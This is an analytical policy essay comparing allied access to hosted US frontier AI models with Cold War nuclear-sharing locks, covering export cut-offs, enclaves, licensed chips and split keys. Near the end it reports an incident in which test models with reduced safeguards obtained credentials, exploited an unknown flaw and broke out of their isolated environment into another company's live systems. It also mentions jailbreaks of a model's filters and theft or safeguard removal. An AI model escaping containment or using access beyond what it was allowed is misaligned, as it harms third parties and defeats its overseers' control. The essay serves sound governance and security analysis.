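Either Britain or the United States could block a nuclear strike with a Thor missile, because a British crew had to launch it and an American officer had to arm its warhead. In June 2026, control of the two AI models rested entirely in the United States. Anthropic could withdraw them on its own, and Washington could make it do so, but no ally could keep them running or even delay the shutdown. Under the Athens guidelines of 1962, the United States had promised to consult its allies on nuclear use "if time permits", but no such promise covered AI models. There was probably time for brief consultation before the shutdown, because Fable had been public for three days and, by Sacks's account, officials had already been arguing with Anthropic about it.

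As a safeguard against unauthorised use, the switch was fast and complete. The weights stayed on the supplier's servers, so no thief could take the model out of its reach. But it was less selective than the coded lock on a bomb, because it cut off people defending hospitals and power grids along with any spies. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreaks reported to it, and other models could do the same things, so there is no sign that the shutdown prevented an attack. It did show that Washington could have stopped an attack that depended on these two models.

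The arrangement clearly failed the allies on access. They lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks and Mythos 5 for at least as long, during a peacetime dispute between an American company and its government that had little to do with them. When Kennedy cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Macmillan at least had time to negotiate a replacement. In 2026 the allies still had Anthropic's older models and those of other companies, which limited the harm. The loss would have been much worse in a war, or if Washington had sent the same letter to every American developer.

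The cut-off also gave allies a reason to want their own models, whereas nuclear sharing was meant to discourage allies from building their own weapons. It is uncertain how many will act on it. South Korea's interest in the bomb grew when American troops left, but a government can run a secret weapons programme for years on a modest budget, while a frontier model needs enormous numbers of chips. Many countries will find it cheaper to keep a second supplier, as Carney suggested.

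Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and a user who has downloaded them can keep using them without anyone's permission. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a few weeks after the American models were cut off, but it must have been training the model long before Lutnick wrote his letter, so China could gain from the cut-off without responding to it.

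## NATO's and Britain's access to AI models since July 2026

By November 2026 NATO was using cybersecurity models made by OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main American rivals, to process up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) a month. In June the US government had cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and it could still do the same with OpenAI's. In September the White House asked developers not to show new models to Britain's official testers, which showed how easily access can lapse.

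### The American rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before his Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part goes through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, decides this with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
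2. It gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. So even a partner that Washington trusts completely gets the model after American agencies do. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, but no ally or foreign government. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead the design work, but the order doesn't name the State Department, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies" that officials coordinate with "as appropriate".

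The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. An ally could download an American model with published weights as soon as anyone else, but the most capable American models are closed. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework forbids developers to share models with foreign governments, and an ally that plans its defences around these models can't look up the answer.

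The White House has also gained influence over who gets access to AI models. In July, sources told CNBC that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats this and adds that the approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. The executive order had called for such a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This doesn't quite contradict the report, because a government can approve a list of partners without approving a release.

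The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, considers the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June. Two weeks after that cut-off, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed in July. But fear can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, since the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the cut-off, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model".

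Whether the scheme is legally voluntary makes little difference to an ally, because a company that needs the US government's goodwill will probably drop a foreign partner when officials ask it to. A formal licensing law might suit allies better, since it could include published criteria and a right of appeal.

### What NATO leaders agreed in Ankara

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Washington lifted the controls on Anthropic. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) says the allies are "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". That sentence commits the allies to using such models, but it doesn't commit anyone to supplying them or keeping them running.

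Before the summit, an official predicted that AI and cyber security would get only brief mentions in the closing statement, according to The Next Web. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus, and she expected talks on the sidelines instead. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, planned to send nobody. Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, said she would go partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to models.

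The Ankara summit produced no known promise to consult allies about AI like the one made about nuclear weapons at Athens in 1962. The State Department, through a spokesperson, insisted that all the allies take up "trusted leading-edge AI". This places an obligation on them but not on the supplier.

The warfighting cloud could eventually change this. If the allies controlled the machines it ran on and an American developer agreed to put its weights there, NATO would have something closer to a sealed facility than to ordinary hosted access. It isn't publicly known whether anyone plans this. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO Communications and Information Agency, told a conference in November that the alliance needs its capabilities ready before a conflict starts. He was there partly to attract suppliers, and EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) reports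 that his agency hopes to offer €2.7 billion of business over two years.

### Daybreak at NATO and in national agencies

Browne's agency gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak, which is open to vetted defenders for authorised security work. They can use it to review software, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes. The figure of 300 billion tokens comes from OpenAI's post of 17 November, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

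"Up to" 300 billion tokens is a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't specify the period it covers. If the period is a month, the rate is about 116,000 tokens a second. OpenAI also calls these "raw" tokens, so the total may well include the same code read many times by an automated agent. At an assumed price of $1 to $10 per million tokens, the bill would be between $300,000 and $3 million a month, which an alliance of 32 countries can easily afford. The figure shows heavy use but is little evidence of how much safer NATO's networks have become.

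The results from European agencies are more informative. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, describes several:

- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use. Fixes are available for all four.
- ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' own networks, reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models. The people who maintain the software assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them.
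- CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment with the models' help. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems, and MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks they had seen.

A 95 per cent confirmation rate is impressive, because false alarms waste the time of the few people who can fix the software. But the rate doesn't reflect OpenAI's models alone, since the reviewers used other models too. They also examined source code and did not test running applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026).

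The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and national agencies in Germany and Poland also have access. So does Ukraine, although it isn't a NATO member. Stan (2026), in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'*, reported in September that OpenAI had opened Daybreak to Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's computer emergency team had dealt with nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025.

NATO has tried Daybreak for more than defence. From 2 to 6 November, its cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, ran the Crossed Swords exercise. More than 250 people from over 40 countries took part, according to *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). They used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations. The organisers stressed that humans should stay in charge.

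*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as training for offensive operations, combined with conventional military action. Such training can be consistent with Daybreak's defensive purpose, since defenders routinely attack practice networks to learn how intruders think. But if an ally wanted to use the same agents against a real enemy's network, OpenAI would presumably be the first to decide whether that counted as authorised work, because it wrote the programme's terms.

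### Who can stop the service

NATO and Britain both depend on permission from an American company and, at least informally, from the American government.

| Question | NATO's use of Daybreak | British tests of unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model? | Apparently OpenAI, or a cloud company working for it; the location is undisclosed | Presumably the developer; the technical terms are undisclosed |
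| Who admits the user? | OpenAI vets users; Washington reportedly approves the list | The developer, if the White House does not object |
| Who can stop access? | OpenAI, or Washington by an order to OpenAI | The developer, or the White House by a request to it |
| How much notice must they give? | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

OpenAI does not appear to have published its contract with NATO, and it isn't known whether the contract obliges the company to keep the service running during a war. It also isn't known whether Gold Eagle's officials approved NATO, the French and the others individually. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI hosts the models. The grounds for this are that OpenAI offers Daybreak as a programme that users get access to, and that nothing public suggests NATO holds any weights.

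At a conference on 18 November, NATO acknowledged that it increasingly depends on commercial systems outside military control to communicate, move forces and sustain operations. The Brussels Times' *NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify* (2026) reports that Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the assistant secretary general responsible, wants allies to hold realistic exercises in "prioritisation, information-sharing, surge support and continuity". In a useful exercise of this kind, the organisers would switch off the AI models halfway through to see what the defenders could still do.

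NATO could also switch suppliers. Browne expects that studying the agency's token use will help it to "evaluate competing solutions", and he has more to spend than before. A NATO official said the alliance's cyberdefence spending had risen tenfold (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*). A second American supplier would protect NATO if OpenAI had a technical failure, raised its prices or fell out with the alliance. It would protect NATO much less against the US government, which could tell both companies to restrict access.

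### The British institute loses and regains its access

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, typically tests advanced models before their developers release them. It helped attack the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model launched in June. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the institute their new models until American agencies had tested them.

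Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that a senior American official defended the request by saying that the companies are American, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier tests, unless the policy had been for the Americans to go first and the British to follow before the launch. In September the launch apparently happened before the British had their turn.

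Anthropic complied with the request. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute. The earlier model was probably Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic restricted access to it after the White House intervened, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but Politico's sources described a request. Neither company replied when Kelly asked for confirmation, so the public doesn't know whether anyone threatened them.

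British officials can presumably use a model like any other customer once a company has released it. The institute lost the chance to find dangerous flaws while the developer could still easily delay the launch. It may also have lost access with fewer safeguards, which outside testers sometimes get, though the terms of its access are secret.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed itself and that the institute could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had lobbied privately for the change. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the White House had apparently been deciding whether British officials could see work done partly in London.

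Britain's restored access still seems to depend on goodwill. Britain wants common international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves. Narayan was about to call publicly for tougher rules when news of the reversal came out. If that disagreement gets worse, no published agreement would stop the White House from making the same request again.

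On 13 October, Britain also renewed an AI security partnership with Canada, another ally in the same position. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests. This could spread what one institute learns, but it can't replace access, because the two countries will have no findings to share about an unreleased model if an American company shows it to neither of them.

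### Custody, lock, consultation and the private key-holder

American custody of these models is stricter in one way than American custody of the Thor missiles in Britain was. RAF crews handled the missiles with their warheads already fitted, whereas NATO's analysts never handle the weights. But company employees guard the weights, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. Allies also have to take OpenAI's security largely on trust, whereas British and German hosts could see American servicemen guarding the bombs on their soil.

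The power to stop the service resembles a permissive action link, except that a locked bomb is unusable until an American sends the code, whereas a hosted model works until someone stops it. This favours the ally in a confused crisis, because the model stays on if nobody in Washington can reach a decision, provided the network connection survives. However, the owner has to notice misuse in time to stop it, which a locked bomb doesn't require.

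Britain's early testing of AI models is the nearest thing to consultation. In NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, allies discuss how the alliance might use American nuclear weapons. The British institute can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but this gives Britain no say in which allies get the model or when Washington may withdraw it. Consultation is also supposed to be a duty, but the White House is not known to have broken any agreement by suspending the British tests. NATO has no known forum where allies discuss access decisions before Washington makes them.

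The AI company's role has no real counterpart in nuclear sharing. Lockheed built the Polaris missile, but it had no say in whether Britain could fire one. OpenAI decides who counts as a trusted defender and what work Daybreak permits, and it could refuse an ally that the US government was willing to help. Anthropic has already refused to let the US military use its models for two purposes. Unlike the American officers who guarded warheads, though, a company earns money from foreign customers, so it has a reason to argue against cutting them off.

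OpenAI also serves its other customers from a limited supply of chips. The United States could set aside particular bombs for a German squadron without competition from civilian customers. In a large cyberattack, NATO, national agencies and thousands of companies might all want far more computing power within the same hour. Ellermann-Kingombe's "prioritisation" and "surge support" would then depend on what OpenAI had promised each of them, and the company has not disclosed whether NATO would come first.

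## Can an AI model be locked as a warhead is?

A coded lock protects an American bomb because the bomb is very hard to rebuild, because forcing the lock ruins it, and because the United States alone holds the codes. The weights of an AI model fail the first condition because they are a computer file, and anyone who can read the file can make a copy that works as well as the original. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens published weights to encryption rather than centrifuges. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source software, and that the government had dropped most restrictions by 2000.

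Encryption can also protect the weights, since an encrypted model is useless without the key. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. A bomb needs its code only once, shortly before it detonates, whereas a model needs readable weights for every word it generates. A lock on a model therefore has to keep working while the model runs, possibly for years, in a building that may belong to someone else.

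Some researchers have tried putting the lock inside the model. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a scheme in which the key is a small set of the model's own parameters. The owner finds the parameters that affect the model's behaviour most, changes them until the model no longer works, and gives the correct values only to approved users. This protects a file that is lost or stolen on its way to an ally, but it doesn't restrain the ally. Once the ally has restored the correct values, it has a complete model that it can copy and that the owner can't lock again. Other proposals lock the machine that runs the model, or keep that machine in the owner's country.

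### Hosted access

Hosted access is the simplest lock, because the weights never leave the supplier. The supplier checks who a customer is, opens an account, filters and logs the requests, and closes the account if it finds misuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through computing hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It puts access control by cloud companies in the top class because they already routinely suspend customers. Cutting off hosted access is also the only method here that a government has used against allies, in June 2026, when the supplier ended up shutting out everyone.

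Identity checks are the weak part. Anthropic could not quickly check nationality in June, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that the Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used ordinary commercial accounts. Ansari considers stricter identity checks on large customers feasible in the near term, but a customer that one company refuses can spread its work across several others. Vetting works best on users such as allied defence ministries, which have no reason to hide who they are and which worry Washington least.

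An ally can't avoid a shutoff by getting the model through another cloud company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers who reached the two models through the big cloud platforms in June lost access when everyone else did, because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier. They add that Cold War export controls restricted machines and blueprints, while the June order restricted a running service. It is far easier to end a service than to recover a machine.

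### Encrypted weights on allied soil

Chip makers already sell the main component of a sealed facility. It is called an enclave, or trusted execution environment, and it is a protected part of a processor that other software on the same machine can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how one works. Applied to an ally's machine, the steps would be these:

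1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. As the machine starts, it computes a short fingerprint of each layer of software, and the chip signs the fingerprints. This step is called attestation.
3. The model's owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software that both sides agreed on.
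4. If everything matches, the owner sends the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
5. The model runs there. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the temporary key that protected its memory.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used GPT-2, an old model, and a five-row sample of a biology dataset. The run took less than two hours. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) concludes that a government body and a company can enforce shared control over a test, but the model and data in this trial were already public, so no secrets were at risk.

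The next trial, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026, used real secrets. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, on confidential questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. Code ran only after both sides approved it, which makes the pilot the closest anyone has come to dual-key control of a commercial model. The party that hosts the enclave has one extra power, which is to turn it off.

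The pilot offers an alliance only limited reassurance, because the enclave ran in Google's own cloud and the weights never left their owner's buildings. It protected a visitor's questions from the host, whereas a facility in Germany or Japan would have to protect the owner's weights from a host that controls the doors and the electricity. Trask and colleagues also list several gaps: the test used a single AI chip; Google could not remove all its proprietary code, so the testers could not inspect everything that ran; and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, so the testers had to trust Google there too. The computing overhead was small, and the slow part was agreeing on contracts and reviewing code.

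Physical access is the most serious problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclaves are designed to resist hostile software, not people who can handle the machine. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that the weights sit unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, where access rules keep other programs out. Encrypting that memory would slow the chip far too much, because the chip reads the weights constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, but says this would probably not survive a physical attack unless engineers hardened the chips substantially.

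An owner would therefore want guards and sensors around the machine, much as American forces guard the bomb vaults in Europe. It might also want a trap like the one Ansari describes, in which a sealed enclosure detects an intrusion and wipes the chip's secrets, if necessary by blowing microscopic fuses. That would come close to the bomb's second condition. The trap could be more sensitive than one on a bomb, because a false alarm would not destroy a warhead. The ally would lose some hours of service and perhaps some chips, but the owner keeps the original weights and can send another copy.

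Confidential computing need not slow a model much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Protection reduced the speed of running a model by about 1 to 3 per cent when the software was set up well, and by 30 to 40 per cent when it was not. It reduced training speed on eight chips by 10 to 13 per cent. Both researchers work for a confidential-computing company, which has an interest in low figures, but they publish their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They measured only speed and assumed that the protection was secure.

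Asad and Grunseid also show that the protection now works across eight chips in one machine, a feature Ansari listed as missing in April 2026. Eight chips may not be enough for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which takes up about 2.8 terabytes. Each chip in the test has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone would fill 16 chips, or two such machines, and Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder. Nobody has publicly shown a model of that size running behind this kind of lock in another country's building. The closest example is a small demonstration in the Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance*, which addresses the relevant problem of leasing a valuable confidential model to a customer the owner doesn't trust.

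An enclave is secure if the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against the user. That suits Washington, because the ally would be the operator and the manufacturer would be American. But the ally would be running sealed American software on American chips inside its own defence network, and it might suspect a hidden switch, as Pakistan once did. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz cites, found that complex safety technology takes more trust to share, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Ding applies this to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI".

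An enclave could still give allies privacy they don't have now. If the supplier can't see an allied general staff's questions, it can't learn from them what worries the staff. But it also can't spot misuse in them, so it would have to choose between monitoring the ally and assuring it of privacy.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

The owner could keep some control over sealed weights by making the chips stop unless it regularly renewed their permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts of such a system. A licence sets how much work a chip may do, a meter on the chip counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature. Each licence also carries the chip's number, so that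 nobody can use it on another chip, and a serial number, so that nobody can use it twice.

Intel already sells something similar, called Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor. Ansari cites a proposal from RAND, an American research institute, in which an AI chip would drop to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Thousands of tiny security blocks would be spread across each chip, each doing a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as routing data. A block does its job only if it has recently received a valid licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the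 circuits around them. The protective skin on a bomb works on the same principle.

A licence works as a dead man's switch. The chip stops by itself when no new licence arrives, so the owner doesn't need to reach it to turn it off. The delay depends on how much time is left on the current licence. If each licence lasts 30 days and the owner issues a new one only when the old one runs out, the ally loses the model 0 to 30 days after the owner decides to refuse, or 15 days on average.

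If a licence lasts *L* days and the owner renews it every *r* days, it expires between *L* − *r* and *L* days after the owner decides to stop renewing it.

| Licence length | Renewal | Use left to the ally after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every day | 0 to 1 day |
| 30 days | Every 30 days | 0 to 30 days |
| 30 days | Every day | 29 to 30 days |
| 90 days | Every 30 days | 60 to 90 days |

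A longer licence gives the ally more assurance and the owner less control, and the renewal schedule determines how much the ally depends on the timing of an outage. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days in June 2026. An ally with a 30-day licence renewed once a month would have had a 37 per cent chance (11 in 30) of keeping the model throughout. If the same licence had been renewed daily, the ally would certainly have kept the model. But the owner would have had to wait about a month for the licence to run out if it had learned that a hostile intelligence service was using the ally's machine.

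Two details of Petrie's design would matter in a war. His chips count operations instead of days, so an ally that ran its model ten times as heavily during a cyberattack would use up a month's allowance in three days. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If bombing cut the power, the ally might have to request new licences from Washington over damaged networks. General Lemnitzer had much the same fear about coded locks in 1962. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. A licence counted in calendar days, with a clock that keeps running through a power cut, would suit an ally better, though O'Gara and colleagues note that every meter needs its own protection against tampering.

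It is also doubtful whether the design would stop a government. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and he treats a state that holds the chips as the more ambitious case. He wants to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, but an ally might need only a few dozen to run one model. Most allies, however, would be reluctant attackers. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who don't care who knows. A government that wants to keep its alliance belongs in the first group, or in the second during a bad quarrel. Ansari thinks it is enough in such cases for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, and he compares this with nuclear inspections.

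Licensing the whole chip is also crude, because without a valid licence the ally can't use the chip for other work either. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a licence could instead cover only particular actions, such as very large training runs. For a sealed facility, it would make sense to license the decryption key, so that an ally without a valid licence would lose access to the American model but could still use the machine.

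Nobody has built chips like those Petrie describes. Ansari classes them as still needing research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then four more years to get enough of them into use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A licence enforced by ordinary software inside an enclave could be ready much sooner, but it would be easier to defeat.

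### Splitting the key among governments

Washington decides alone under every method described so far. The alternative is to divide the decryption key among governments, so that several must contribute their shares before a model can run.

The mathematics for splitting a key among governments is old and reliable. To let any two of three governments rebuild the key, it can be set as the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, with each government given a different point elsewhere on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the governments receive the heights 10, 13 and 16, at steps 1, 2 and 3. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but many lines pass through a single point. In practice the numbers are enormous and the arithmetic wraps round like a clock, so one share alone reveals nothing about the key. For a key that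 needs both of two governments, one can hold a random number and the other the difference between that number and the key.

| Who holds the key | Who can block use | Who can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | The United States | The United States |
| Two of two: the United States and Britain | Either government | Only both together |
| Two of three: the United States, Britain and Germany | Any two together | Any two together |
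| The United States and one of two allies | The United States, or both allies together | The United States with either ally |

With a two-of-two key, either government can block use, as with the Thor missiles. This would not have helped the allies in June 2026, because they could already choose not to use the model and wanted a way to keep it running. A two-of-three key would have helped, because any two governments can proceed without the third. If each government independently agrees to a justified use with a probability of 0.85, the figure in Aambø's model, a two-of-two key allows that use 72 per cent of the time and a two-of-three key 94 per cent.

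But with the two-of-three key, Britain and Germany could run an American model against American wishes. That would be proliferation under the definition used for warheads, and Kennedy would not accept it in the Multilateral Force. The last rule in the table keeps the American veto, so it doesn't change the allies' position. Splitting the key can divide the power to decide in almost any proportion, but it can't give the allies assured access and the United States a veto at once. A compromise might apply the two-of-three rule only to the decisions that hurt allies most, such as a sudden withdrawal of access in wartime, and leave decisions about new models to Washington.

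Officials also have to combine their shares of the key inside an enclave. If they use an ordinary computer, whoever runs it can keep the whole key and use it without asking them again. A split key is therefore only as secure as the enclave's hardware. Ansari, writing about permission to train new models, calls shared cryptographic control by several governments speculative, notes that it has no prototype, and asks what should happen when one government fails to respond. The Google pilot was already a modest prototype for running an existing model, since nothing ran without two approvals.

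Governments could also divide the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes giving each party a different part of the weights, so that none can run the model alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a variant in which one monitored data centre does a small but essential part of the calculation, such as a single layer of the network. If the United States kept that layer, an ally could steal everything in its own data centre and still not have a working model. The model would need a constant connection to the United States, and would stop working if the cable were cut. The connection would also limit its speed. If a message takes 80 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and return, and the model needs one round trip for each token, it can't write more than about 12 tokens a second in any one conversation. It can hold many conversations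 at once, so the total output could still be large.

### What gets past the locks

These methods mainly control where the weights are and who can run them. Theft is the worst failure, since *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The theft could also happen at home, where every developer keeps readable copies for its own engineers. Securing a copy in Germany is of little use if the one in California is easier to reach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's promise to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", and gave it no marks for measurable thresholds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using enclaves at home too, to guard against insiders and intruders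 who have already broken into the servers.

An ally could distill a model, meaning train another model on its answers, without stealing anything. An enclave that hides the ally's questions from the supplier makes distillation harder to notice. Limits on the volume of queries slow it down, but an ally that uses a model as heavily as NATO does would still have plenty of answers to train on.

Once someone has the weights in readable form, they can train the model to ignore its safeguards. Authorised users can also misuse a model whose safeguards are intact, because the locks don't keep them out. A bomb could likewise be misused by those who received its code once the president had released it, but few people ever expected to receive such a code. An allied cyber agency might have hundreds of analysts with access to the model on an ordinary working day.

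Finally, a model may itself be able to break the lock. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, points out that nuclear security depends on controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models with reduced safeguards, in an environment that it believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. They reject the headline that the models had "gone rogue" and blame the people who had removed the safeguards and isolated the test badly. That seems fair, but the accident should still worry anyone designing a sealed facility, because much of the lock is software and allies most want the models that are best at finding software flaws.

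### A weapon without a moment of launch

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is a mistake, for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It has no scarce ingredient like plutonium that a few governments can control, and they doubt that chips can be controlled that way, given reports of large-scale smuggling to China. And a state either has the bomb or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

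The first reason is the most damaging to the idea of a lock. A president can authorise a nuclear strike because it is one decision, which no president has made since 1945. If an average request takes 10,000 tokens, NATO's peak use of 300 billion tokens a month is a million requests a day from one customer, most of them routine, such as checking a log file. No official could approve each of them, and there is no single moment of launch at which to ask for approval. The owner can approve only the user, the purpose or the period, and has to hope that none of the requests is seriously harmful.

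| | Warhead | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the lock protects | An object that very few factories can rebuild | A file that anyone who can read it can copy |
| When the owner consents | Once, before use | For a period, or for as long as the model runs |
| Effect of forcing the lock | Ruins the weapon | May erase the key, but earlier copies still work |
| Sign of a theft | An empty vault | Possibly none |
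| What normal use gives away | Nothing about the design | Answers that a user can distil |
| Value with age | An old bomb still deters | An old model loses much of its advantage |

The last row partly favours the lock. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years it takes an eighth as much. A lock on a model may therefore need to hold only until other developers can build something as good, whereas a lock on a bomb has to hold for decades. Hardware that a patient government would eventually break into might still last long enough to protect a model.

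Hatz defends the comparison on the grounds that even a failed analogy is a useful lesson. She found that many scholars use nuclear history to work out what won't transfer to AI. On that view, the history of the bomb's lock is helpful even if nobody ever builds a lock for an AI model, because it shows what one would need.

A more practical reply to the critics is that an owner can lock one narrow capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and leave everything else open. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, the filtered public version of Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to add schemes that would keep the models available to allied cyber agencies, power companies and emergency teams even when a government restricts access for everyone else. Restricting access this way requires thousands of decisions about users, roughly what a security-clearance office already handles,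 instead of millions about requests.

Access controls can't easily distinguish attack from defence, because defenders look for the same flaws as intruders. They restrict access by user instead, and may admit or exclude the wrong people. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restricting foreign access to these capabilities also shuts out allied safety institutes, which weakens the evidence everyone needs in a crisis. The filters on the public version also have to work, and a flaw in Fable's filters led to the June cut-off.

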